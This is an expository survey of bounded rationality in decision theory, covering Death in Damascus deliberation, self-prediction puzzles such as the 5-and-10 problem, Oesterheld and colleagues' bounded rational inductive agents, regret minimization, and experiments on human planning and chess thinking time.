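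Schwarz adds a version in which Death always foresees how indecision ends but predicts straight decisions only 60% of the time. A straight decision gives the man a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives him none. Choosing a city outright therefore seems better, but whichever he chooses, he will think the other would have been safer. Schwarz is unsure how the theory should handle this case. It might forbid every option, give no verdict, or need a backup rule. One reader replied that indecision isn't itself an option. Schwarz agreed, but thought that a theory that allows indecision as a solution still has to take its consequences into account.

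### Acting before they settle

Huttegger thinks it is reasonable to require full information when comparing the best versions of two theories, but calls it "a tall order" for agents with limited resources, because real deliberation always uses some of those resources. If dawn is breaking and the man has only reached p = 0.49, he can't keep deliberating until he reaches 0.4.

Armendt argues that the man doesn't have to. On his account, causal decision theory always evaluates the options by the agent's current beliefs. If deliberation stops early because the agent is tired, busy or out of time, the rational act is the one that looks best then. At p = 0.49 the man should stay in Damascus. If he had started at p = 0.1 and run out of time immediately, he should have gone to Aleppo.

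This is also Armendt's reply to Egan, who offered examples like Johnny's to refute causal decision theory. Egan objected that the theory recommends an act that the agent confidently expects to make things worse. Armendt answers that it recommends the act only before the agent has that expectation. Once Johnny comes to think he is a psychopath, the theory recommends not pushing. Armendt suspects that the intuition against such acts comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping for no reason, when one more step would make pushing attractive again.

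The reply seems right as far as it goes. A recommendation can change with the evidence, as a weather forecast does, without being fickle. But the forecaster doesn't know today what tomorrow's forecast will be, whereas the man can often work out where his deliberation will end, here by solving 0.8 − p = p. Skyrms derives a principle for such cases from the requirement that an agent's credence equal the average of the credences it expects to have later: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." If the man knows that his credence that Death will be in Aleppo will end at 0.4, he shouldn't hold it at 0.7 now. This is a stronger reason to prefer settled estimates than the threat of regret, but it applies only to agents that can foresee where they will settle.

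Many agents can't predict where their estimates will settle. Armendt observes that with uneven payoffs and several options, finding the resting point is a hard problem, and a stable one may not exist. An agent that can't predict this point has no better guide than its current estimates. Skyrms says much the same in his 1990 book on deliberation.

Settling can even be a bad idea. In one of Skyrms's examples, you choose one of three shells and keep what is under it. A very good predictor has filled the shells according to which one it expected you to choose, and you will be shot if you try to randomize.

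| Prediction | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only choice that still looks best once you expect to make it, and it pays ten cents. If you start out almost sure that you won't choose it, deliberation leaves you undecided between the other two, with a credence of 2/3 that you will choose shell 2 and 1/3 that you will choose shell 3. If you get nothing for failing to choose, you would do better to pick shell 2 or 3 immediately, because you will get at least $10 even if the predictor is right.

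The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Armendt expects Joyce to accept that an agent may act early when the drawbacks of further thought are large enough. He also offers a shortcut that both sides can use. An agent that recognizes this type of problem knows that deliberation would end in a tie, so it can skip the calculation and pick an option. If there are many options, it may need another rule of thumb to exclude those that deliberation would rule out. The shortcut is sensible for the man if Death can't foresee his whims. But if he always breaks ties by staying at home, and knows it, his inclination toward Aleppo is 0 and his estimates start changing again.

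### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Skyrms's model works only if the man has a credence about what he will do. Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that people shouldn't use such credences while deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn argued for something similar in 1977.

Levi bans credences about one's own choices to avoid a problem that arises from betting on them. Suppose someone prefers act a to act b, and can buy a ticket that pays 1 if they choose a. They can buy the ticket and then choose a, so they are sure to collect and should pay any price up to 1. If a credence is the price at which someone would bet, their credence that they will choose a must be 1, and they must regard b as something that won't happen. But then b is no longer an option. Only a is left, so a theory of choice no longer applies.

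He claims that they are idle, because an agent can't use them to work out the expected value of its options. He doesn't claim that having them is inconsistent. Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that someone who isn't sure of choosing a after buying the ticket may well refuse to pay nearly 1 for it, since they have almost nothing to gain. Someone can be willing to buy the ticket and choose a as a package without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Levi answers that the package is one of the options, so the agent can't doubt that choosing it would bring about both parts.

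That answer works for an agent with complete control over its next act. It is less convincing for a bounded agent that has seen its own intentions fail. Ann, who avoided looking at a coin toss because she might commit the gambler's fallacy, had a credence about her own future choice and used it well. Levi could reply that she was predicting a later choice while deliberating about an earlier one, which he allows. The man in Damascus is predicting the same choice he is deliberating about, so the objection does apply to him.

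Joyce has defended credences about one's own acts against Levi since 2002. In his view, an agent that regards itself as free doesn't have to match its beliefs about its own acts to its earlier evidence about them, because making the decision helps to make the belief true. Yang Liu and Huw Price argued in 2020 that much of the dispute is about words. On their account, Levi's side is right if credences are defined as betting prices, but a slightly broader definition allows credences about one's own acts. They also think that Joyce concedes most of what Levi's side wanted by making his claim about earlier evidence.

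The Damascus calculation may not depend on who is right. In the worked example, p represents both the man's inclination and his credence about what the book says. Only the credence is used to calculate the values of the cities, and what the book says isn't one of his acts. He can notice that he is leaning toward Aleppo, as he might notice that he is hungry, and treat it as evidence of what a good predictor would have written. This requires a belief about his present state of mind, but perhaps not a prediction of his choice.

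### Whether to deliberate further

Good's theorem, that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse, doesn't imply that the man should keep deliberating until his estimates settle. Skyrms calls that inference a kind of fallacy of composition. Each step may be worth taking if a choice will follow it, but an agent that took every such step would never act if it always had more free information available and could always postpone the choice. The agent has to assess a whole strategy of deliberating, including the chance that it ends without a decision. One way to guarantee a decision is to set a time limit, after which the agent chooses at random, with probabilities equal to its current inclinations.

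Armendt, like Russell and Wefald, would use expected utility to compare thinking further with choosing now. At p = 0.7, staying in Damascus is worth 0.7 by the man's current credences. By the same credences, deliberating to the resting point and then going to Aleppo with probability 0.4 is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. Strangely, further thought seems to lower his expected utility by 0.24 even if it takes no effort.

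The comparison is mistaken because the man is predicting a change in his credences that he hasn't yet made. If he knows enough to calculate the 0.46, he knows enough to move to 0.4 immediately. Both cities are then worth 0.4, so the remaining steps would gain him nothing, and any effort they took would be a loss. If he doesn't know where his credences will end up, he can't do this calculation and has to judge from experience whether more thought tends to help with choices like this one.

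All these calculations assume that the man in Damascus has two options. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, calls it a fiction that an agent is simply given the options it chooses from. This fiction leaves out features of the situation that intuitively matter a great deal to whether the decision is good, and Douven shows how a recognizably Bayesian theory can include them. More thought about the same two cities can at best bring the man to a tie between them. If he has an hour left, he would probably do better to look for a third place to go.

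## An offer whose payoff depends on the agent's own choice

The man in Damascus couldn't read Death's appointment book, so his credence about which city it named could settle at an intermediate value. An agent that can work out everything about its situation, including its own choice, may have no credence it can settle on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) shows this with the simplified adversarial offer, in which a computer program chooses between two options. The sure option pays 1/2. The contrary option pays 1 if the program, run on this problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise.

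| The program's choice | Sure option is worth | Contrary option is worth | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 1/2 | 1 | Contrary |
| Contrary | 1/2 | 0 | Sure |

Suppose the program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose also that it has the correct value for each option and takes the better one.

1. If it chooses the sure option, the contrary option is worth 1. The program knows this, so it takes the contrary option instead, which contradicts the assumption.
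2. If it chooses the contrary option, that option is worth 0. The program knows this too, so it takes the sure option instead, which is again a contradiction.
3. It has no other choices, so no such program can exist.

An agent with unlimited computing power could have named the right digit in the pi game. More computing power doesn't help here, because whatever the program concludes about its own choice gives it a reason to choose differently. Logical omniscience, which was only unrealistic for the contestant, is therefore impossible for this program.

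An outside programmer does not have this difficulty. Programs that choose the sure option receive 1/2 and programs that choose the contrary option receive 0, so the sure option is better. No program ever receives the 1, which appears only in a claim about what an untaken option would have yielded. Oesterheld and colleagues set out to build a theory of choice that does not use such claims.

They admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic. But ordinary games have the same elements, since each player tries to predict the others and may gain by proving the others' predictions wrong.

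### Taking $5 when $10 is available

Knowing one's own choice can cause trouble even if nobody is trying to outwit the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to write down a way of reasoning that always picks it.

A common method is to calculate the expected utility of each act assuming the agent does it. This uses the formula P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), where A is the act and B is a possible result. If the agent already knows that it won't do A, then P(A) is 0 and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids this by treating "I do A" as a sentence in the agent's own language. An agent that doesn't yet know the details of its own policy can give that sentence a probability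 between 0 and 1, but only until it finds out what it is going to do.

An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong in a stranger way. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much money each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

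1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's system of logic can prove this.
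4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, it is true", it can prove the sentence itself. The system can therefore prove P.

Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its logic is sound, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the error, because searching longer leads the agent to the proof.

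A small doubt about its own choice often doesn't help the agent either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is almost sure it will go left at a fork. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. Its estimate for going right is well defined but conditional on this damage, so going right looks terrible even if the road on the right is better.

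### Why accurate beliefs are not enough

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a logical inductor can fail to learn what the $10 is worth, even though no efficient trader can beat its market prices in the long run. The agent in the paper uses these prices to estimate what it would get from each act, and takes the act with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take it. The trader never loses money, so it can make the same bets every day, and the agent takes the $5 forever.

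An obvious remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any act whose probability has fallen below some small number ε. It then learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. But an occasional bad act may be disastrous, and trying an act at random can have different results from choosing it deliberately.

Suppose the agent also receives up to $100, in proportion to how confidently the market predicts that it will take the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 gets about $105 each time, and one that almost always takes the $10 gets little more than $10. But the market can't predict when the agent will experiment, so in the experiments the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 and loses most of the bonus. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to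 applying for a job as a security guard when the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject a habitual thief but might hire someone who later stole once on an unpredictable impulse.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns what the agent already knows. The agent sees the result of a coin flip, which a powerful predictor doesn't see, and then takes either $5 or $10. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives a bonus of up to $100, depending on how confident the predictor is that it would have taken the $5 on tails. The best plan is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, which averages (110 + 5) / 2 = $57.50. But once the agent has seen tails, it has nothing to gain by taking the $5, so it always takes the $10, gets no bonus and averages $10. Garrabrant compares the problem to poker, where a player may have to accept a loss with some hands to avoid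 revealing others. An agent with an ordinary prior could choose the plan it would have chosen before it saw the coin. Logical inductors don't have a prior in this sense, and nobody knew how to give them an equivalent.

### A choice and a promise

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent over an endless series of decisions. In each round t, the agent faces a finite list of options, chooses one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The other options have no defined reward in that round. The agent also gives an estimate eₜ of its reward when it chooses.

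The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, which are rules for choosing. In every round, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward, hₜ, for choosing it. The set might include all programs that fit into 8 megabytes, or all programs that run within a certain time. A *bounded rational inductive agent* meets two conditions.

**No overestimation.** On average, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run. That is, as the number of rounds T grows, the limit of

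(1/T) · Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ)

must not be above 0, where the sum covers rounds 1 to T.

**Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without a reason. If it keeps rejecting a hypothesis forever, it must also keep testing it, which means choosing what the hypothesis recommends and seeing what happens. The record of the hypothesis is

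Σₜ (rₜ − hₜ)

where the sum covers only the tests. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall toward minus infinity. In other words, the agent may permanently distrust a hypothesis only if the hypothesis keeps breaking its promises.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. Together, the conditions require the agent to estimate at least as much as any reliable hypothesis promises, and then to earn that much.

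Suppose the agent faces the adversarial offer in every round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. The sure option pays exactly 1/2, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 whenever the agent tests it, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, then, the agent's estimate is at least 1/2. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn at least 1/2 on average. The contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the proportion of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option must approach 100%. The contradiction doesn't arise, because nobody has to know what the contrary option would have paid.

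The theory also deals with bets on pi. In round t, the agent can take either a known sum xₜ or a ticket that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. We assume the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises xₜ, which is exactly what that option pays. Others always recommend the ticket and promise slightly less than 1/2, such as 0.49. The ticket pays 1/2 on average, so their records rise in the long run. To cover all of these hypotheses, the agent must eventually average at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ. It can do this only by nearly always taking the ticket when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known sum when xₜ is above 1/2. For example, if xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent will average 0.55, compared with 0.45 for always taking the known sum and 0.50 for always taking the ticket.

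The promises are essential because a simpler theory that followed whichever rules had produced high rewards in the past could favor a worse rule. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds, and receives the number it chooses. If it tests "take the higher number" only in odd rounds and "take the lower number" only in even rounds, the worse rule appears better, by 0.6 to 0.4. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 in even rounds avoids this unfair comparison, because the agent cannot keep rejecting that promise without testing it. Testing rules at random, as in a medical trial, would also work, but the agent would need a source of randomness unrelated to the rewards.

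### An auction for control of the next choice

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the same reward as the agent. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money until they can no longer win.

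Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that early bad luck doesn't exclude it forever. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up without limit over time, but the total given to all hypotheses in a round must shrink toward zero. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n · i²) in round n.

Suppose only two hypotheses compete over the adversarial offer, both starting with nothing. Number 1 recommends the sure option and promises 0.5. Number 2 recommends the contrary option, promises 1, and receives an allowance of 1/(4n) in round n. Whenever number 2 has saved more than 0.5, it wins the auction, the agent gets nothing, and number 2 loses its savings. This happens only seven times in the first million rounds, starting with rounds 5, 34, 249 and 1,837. The agent takes the sure option in all the others.

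The auction takes little computation beyond running the hypotheses, since the agent only has to update the accounts and find the highest bid. A logical inductor is much slower because it has to search for prices at which its combined traders won't trade. But the agent always needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could predict the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow its recommendation, so it would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it.

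### Guarantees, lotteries and games

The argument about the sure option also applies whenever the agent can, in every round, efficiently identify an option that pays at least some amount Lₜ and efficiently calculate Lₜ. If the agent covers all efficiently computable hypotheses, its average earnings per round will, in the long run, be at least the average of the Lₜ. So if it can always decline an offer and keep what it has, nobody can go on extracting money from it forever, which is a long-run version of protection against Dutch books.

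A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs only look random. Suppose an option has a known average payoff μₜ in each round, and no method within the agent's computing power can pick out in advance a set of rounds where the payoffs average more or less than the μₜ. In the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of the μₜ. The same holds with probability 1 for genuine lotteries. When all the options are lotteries with efficiently computable averages, the agent therefore learns from experience to choose the one with the highest expected reward, as expected utility theory recommends, without being logically omniscient.

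The theorem on games is weaker than it may first appear. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. These illustrative payoffs go to the player choosing the row:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/3 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player can guarantee a payoff of 1/3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents will each earn at least 1/3 on average. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1/3, some pair of these agents will come as close to it as we like. So some pairs will nearly always cooperate. Cooperation in repeated games usually depends on threats to retaliate later, but here it doesn't, because the agents care only about the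 current round.

The proof constructs agents whose tests are far from fair. Each agent estimates its reward at, say, 1/2. In most rounds both cooperate and neither counts the round as a test. Occasionally, in rounds they coordinate, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 1/2 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 earns 1/3 in these rounds. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6 also fails, because the agent tests it only when the other player defects. The theory allows this because it lets agents decide when to test. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that it is likely.

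Oesterheld explained the uncertainty in an interview with Filan (2023). An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because both always make the same choice and so get 2/3 for cooperating and 1/3 for defecting. If the agents differ, a hypothesis may base defection on something unrelated to the other agent's choice, perhaps a pixel on the wall, and cooperation then breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

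### Regret, and choosing at random

The main alternative is regret minimization, which also compares an agent with a set of rules or advisers. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by following the best adviser throughout. Regret minimization usually requires the average regret per round to approach zero. Oesterheld gives the example of a chess beginner who receives advice from ten people, one of them a grandmaster. A sensible beginner should learn to do at least as well as they would have done by following the grandmaster's advice.

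This requirement is natural, but it depends on what the options the agent didn't take would have paid. The next table applies it to a deterministic program that faces the adversarial offer many times. The third column is based on the theory's assumption that the payoffs would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently.

| Share of rounds in which it takes the sure option | Average reward | Average reward from the better fixed option | Average regret |
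|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Average regret can't fall below 0.25, so no deterministic program can meet the requirement. Worse, a program that reaches that minimum earns only half as much as one that always takes the sure option.

The standard solution is to choose at random. Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose between the options, and whoever sets the payoffs can run the program but has to use a separate coin. The contrary option then pays 1 half the time, so both options are worth 1/2 on average and the program has no regret. The program could earn more by taking the sure option three-quarters of the time, for an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625. But always taking the contrary option would then appear to earn 0.75, so a program that minimizes regret would not choose this mix. Minimizing regret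 may therefore require an agent to randomize, but not with the probabilities that earn the most.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a clearer example based on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for being likely to turn down a small extra sum. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more.

| Probability of choosing option 1 | Expected reward | Expected regret |
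|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimizes regret learns to choose option 2, which gives it the lowest possible reward. It has no regret, because option 1 would have given it no more. But both rewards are low because the agent is so unlikely to choose option 1.

A causal decision theorist could reply that option 2 is the right choice, since choosing it doesn't lower either payoff and always earns a little more. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and their own agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. The example is harder to dismiss if option 2 pays exactly the same as option 1. Regret is then zero whatever the agent does, so the criterion is indifferent between earning 0.25 and earning 0.75, although an agent that could choose its own habits would surely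 care about the difference.

Their objection to requiring randomness is partly philosophical. They accept that computer programs can almost always randomize in practice, since an opponent would need to know the machine's exact state and every random input to predict the output. But they prefer a theory that makes as few assumptions as possible about the problems an agent faces, and some agents may have no private coin. This is a reason not to make rationality depend on randomizing, but an agent can still use a coin when it would help.

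### Good behavior in the long run only

As with logical inductors, no finite number of mistakes counts against the agent, not even taking the contrary option for a million rounds. How quickly it learns depends on how soon it gives money to a good hypothesis and how much it gives to bad ones. If it gives out more money, it finds good hypotheses sooner but also follows bad ones more often.

For the same reason, the theory can't be used to judge a single choice. Oesterheld and colleagues start with a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi. Their theory implies that an agent facing many such choices will learn to take the 0.6, but not that it must do so the first time. They say that in practice we couldn't use any theory to work out what odds to accept on an unsolved mathematical conjecture. Bounded optimality can be used to judge programs over a finite period,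 but somebody then has to find the best one.

The agent also never stops experimenting. A logical inductor can test a new trader with a tiny amount of money, which barely affects its prices, but an agent can test advice about what to do only by following it. As Oesterheld told Filan, if someone advises you to exercise more and you ignore them, you never learn whether they were right. His agents must therefore keep following hypotheses that have done badly, though less and less often. This is harmless when a mistake loses half a point, but in a dangerous environment a single mistake could destroy the agent.

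The theory also ignores how a choice affects later rounds. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the agent's rewards for the next thousand days, the agent still learns to take it. When the agent's decisions divide into separate episodes, it can treat a plan for a whole episode as one choice. Otherwise, Oesterheld suggests having hypotheses bid on the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and paying the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. He hadn't analyzed this in detail, but he noted that a hypothesis with an excellent hundred-step plan might lose one of the next 99 auctions to a worse hypothesis, which makes the plan worth less from the start.

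### Agents that predict their own actions

One approach to planning and self-reference is to have agents predict their own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but assumes that it is outside the one it acts in. In a version called joint AIXI, the agent tries to explain its actions and observations by the same rules. The results for this approach are mixed.

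In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further. Their agents have credences about whole universes, including themselves and any other agents. An agent that sees itself leaning toward cooperation can treat this as evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. It can therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Unlike Oesterheld and colleagues' agents, it can also plan for later rewards.

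These advantages depend on a "grain of truth", meaning the agent must give some probability to the universe it is actually in. This is hard to satisfy when the universe includes other agents that are also trying to predict this one. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Filan notes that these are more powerful than any computer that exists. The agents with this guarantee are therefore idealized, whereas a real computer can run Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, though it may have to wait a long time for good decisions.

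## People who pay to look ahead: laboratory tests

The auction in the last section lets a program learn to choose well with limited computing power. People also have limited time and memory, and psychologists have tested how they deal with this. If thinking were perfect and took no time or effort, people would always choose the option with the highest exact expected utility and would have no reason to think longer about some decisions than others. If better estimates take time and effort, people should be selective about what they think about and for how long. Psychologists can't easily tell which description fits because they can't watch another person's thoughts.

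### A spider in a web of hidden rewards

The Mouselab-MDP task makes some of this process visible by requiring people to click on each thing they want to consider. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) credits the task to Callaway, Lieder and colleagues in 2017, who adapted it from a method that Payne introduced in 1976. Members of this group later ran four experiments with 777 people in total.

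In the first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web along one of eight routes, each three steps long. Each of the sixteen circles in the web hid −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Clicking on a circle revealed its number but made the player wait three seconds. Players could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. They could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked, and they earned a cent for every two points.

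The drawback of looking ahead was therefore the wait. Suppose a player dislikes each wait as much as losing λ points. Without any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average. If the player clicks on one of the first circles and finds 10 or 5, that route is now worth that much on average. If the number is negative, the player can take another route, still worth 0. One click raises the expected score to (10 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 3.75, so a player whose λ is above 3.75 should never click.

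The researchers compared people with the strategy that maximizes the average score after subtracting λ for every click. The web can be in over four billion states, depending on which numbers the player has revealed and what they are. A computer can work backward through these states, as minimax does in chess, to find the best next click or when to stop. Unlike Russell and Wefald's one-step rule, this calculation includes the value of later clicks.

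People did well by this standard, scoring 0.92 points per round less than the best strategy could with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. In 81.5% of their clicks, they looked further along a route that was best or tied for best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The best strategy does this 75% to 100% of the time, and more often when λ is high. Consistent with this, people who clicked less often kept more closely to the best-looking route. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if clicks were free for everyone.

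The researchers also tested how well models predicted each click. They fitted each model to four-fifths of a person's rounds and used it to predict the rest. The rival models included random clicking, the one-step rule and 48 combinations of simple search rules. They scored each model by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually did. The last column converts the totals into an average per round, over 2,375 rounds.

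| Rival model | Log-likelihood below the optimal model's | Probability the optimal model gave to a round's clicks, relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best-looking route (best-first) | over 1,250 | at least 1.7 times as high |
| Other search orders, one-step rule, random clicking | over 3,981 | at least 5.3 times as high |

The result was much closer when each person was considered separately. The optimal model best predicted 45 people, a best-first rule 41, and another model nine. The optimal model and the best-first rule are hard to tell apart in this web because following the best-looking route is nearly optimal.

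The second experiment separated them by changing where the large gains and losses were. Each of its 298 participants played in one of three kinds of web, all of which had four routes of five steps.

| Location of large gains and losses | What the best strategy resembles | Best predictor of people's clicks |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Checking the start of every route | Optimal model, by 1,276 |
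| Any step | Following the best-looking route | Best-first rule, by 2,150 |
| Last step | Following one route to its end | Optimal model, by 606 |

People changed their strategy to suit the web, which no single search rule would lead them to do. But a simple rule clearly beat the optimal model when large rewards could be anywhere, so people may have a stock of good rules rather than a general method for finding the best one.

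In the third experiment, people could click on any circle immediately. When the largest rewards were at the end, people tended to look there first, as they should. When the rewards were equally large everywhere, they mostly worked forward from the start, though under the optimal model, the first and second steps are equally good places to look. The researchers suspect that thinking about events out of order takes extra effort.

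These experiments make planning easier than it usually is. The screen shows every number a player has revealed, so nobody has to remember them, and players get immediate feedback over many rounds. People might plan worse without this help.

### Thinking time in twelve million chess games

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* observes that most planning studies have used problems small enough to search completely. Chess is far too large for that. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined about 12.5 million games that people played on the website Lichess in 2019.

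They first had to measure how much a player could gain by thinking about a position. They used a chess program, Stockfish, to find the best move when looking one step ahead and the best move when looking fifteen steps ahead. The benefit of computation is the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as judged by the deeper search. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. In one position, Black's queen can capture a pawn, which looks good at first but allows White to force checkmate, so thinking is very valuable there.

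Players thought longer when the benefit was higher, under all eleven time limits. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time slightly more.

This measure depends on the result of the deeper search, which players can't know before they think. Russek and colleagues therefore made a second measure, which treats the value of each move after further thought as uncertain and averages the benefit over the possibilities. It predicted thinking time better than the first. Players even took longer over uncertain positions where the deeper search confirmed their first choice. Thinking didn't improve the move in those positions, but the players couldn't have known that beforehand. Like the doctor with three drugs, they had to act on what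 might be true. The second measure still relies on information players don't have, however, because it uses the deeper search to calculate how uncertain they should be.

Russek and colleagues also measured directly how using time affected a player's chance of winning. For every combination of advantage and seconds left, they counted how often the player won, including only positions where the opponent still had plenty of time. A player's chances fell faster the more time they used, and the fall was steeper when they had less time left. If the loss grew with the square of the time spent, for example, a benefit four times as large would justify thinking for only twice as long. Thinking time should therefore rise with the benefit, but more and more slowly, and the players' thinking time followed this pattern.

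The players' timing didn't fully match the predictions. Given the measured value of their time, they should have moved faster and faster as it ran down, but they moved fastest at the start and end of the game and slowest in the middle. They may have started fast because they had memorized their opening moves. The researchers also chose a scaling factor of 20,000 to convert the program's search times into human ones. And however valuable their time is, people generally take longer over harder choices, with a similar leveling off, though this alone wouldn't explain the effect of the time limits.

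### When one sample is enough

People often answer questions as if they had considered only one or two possibilities. Researchers asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of just one or a few cakes.

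Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that this may be the best use of time, even though it looks careless. In their model, a person must choose between two options, one of which is right. Like Icard's simulated agents, the person draws samples of how things might be, then chooses the option that is right in most of them.

Suppose the evidence makes one option 70% likely to be right. An ideal agent always chooses it and is right 70% of the time. Someone who draws one sample chooses it only 70% of the time, so they are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. More samples bring them closer to 70% but leave less time for other decisions.

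The next table assumes, as Vul and colleagues do, that all strengths of evidence are equally likely. In this example, the person has ten minutes, drawing each sample takes one second, and carrying out a choice takes five. A right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one.

| Samples per decision | Right answers | Decisions in ten minutes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 120 | 0 |
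| 1 | 66.7% | 100 | 33 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 75 | 30 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 60 | 26 |
| Ideal agent, no thinking time | 75.0% | 120 | 60 |

The first sample gives two-thirds of the possible improvement in accuracy, and later ones add little. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If mistakes carry no penalty and drawing a sample takes as long as acting, guessing at random is best. They also tried rules that stop sampling once one option is far enough ahead, and these used about as few samples.

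The argument for drawing few samples holds only if the person has more decisions to make that matter equally. Someone with one important choice and a free afternoon gains nothing by finishing early, so they should draw many more samples. Icard's simulation, like that argument, favored small numbers of samples.

### Noisy choice and the price of information

A person who samples will sometimes choose differently in the same situation. A common way to model this variation is to make the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(b · u), where u is the option's utility and b is zero or more. With two options worth 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better one is

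exp(b) / (exp(b) + 1)

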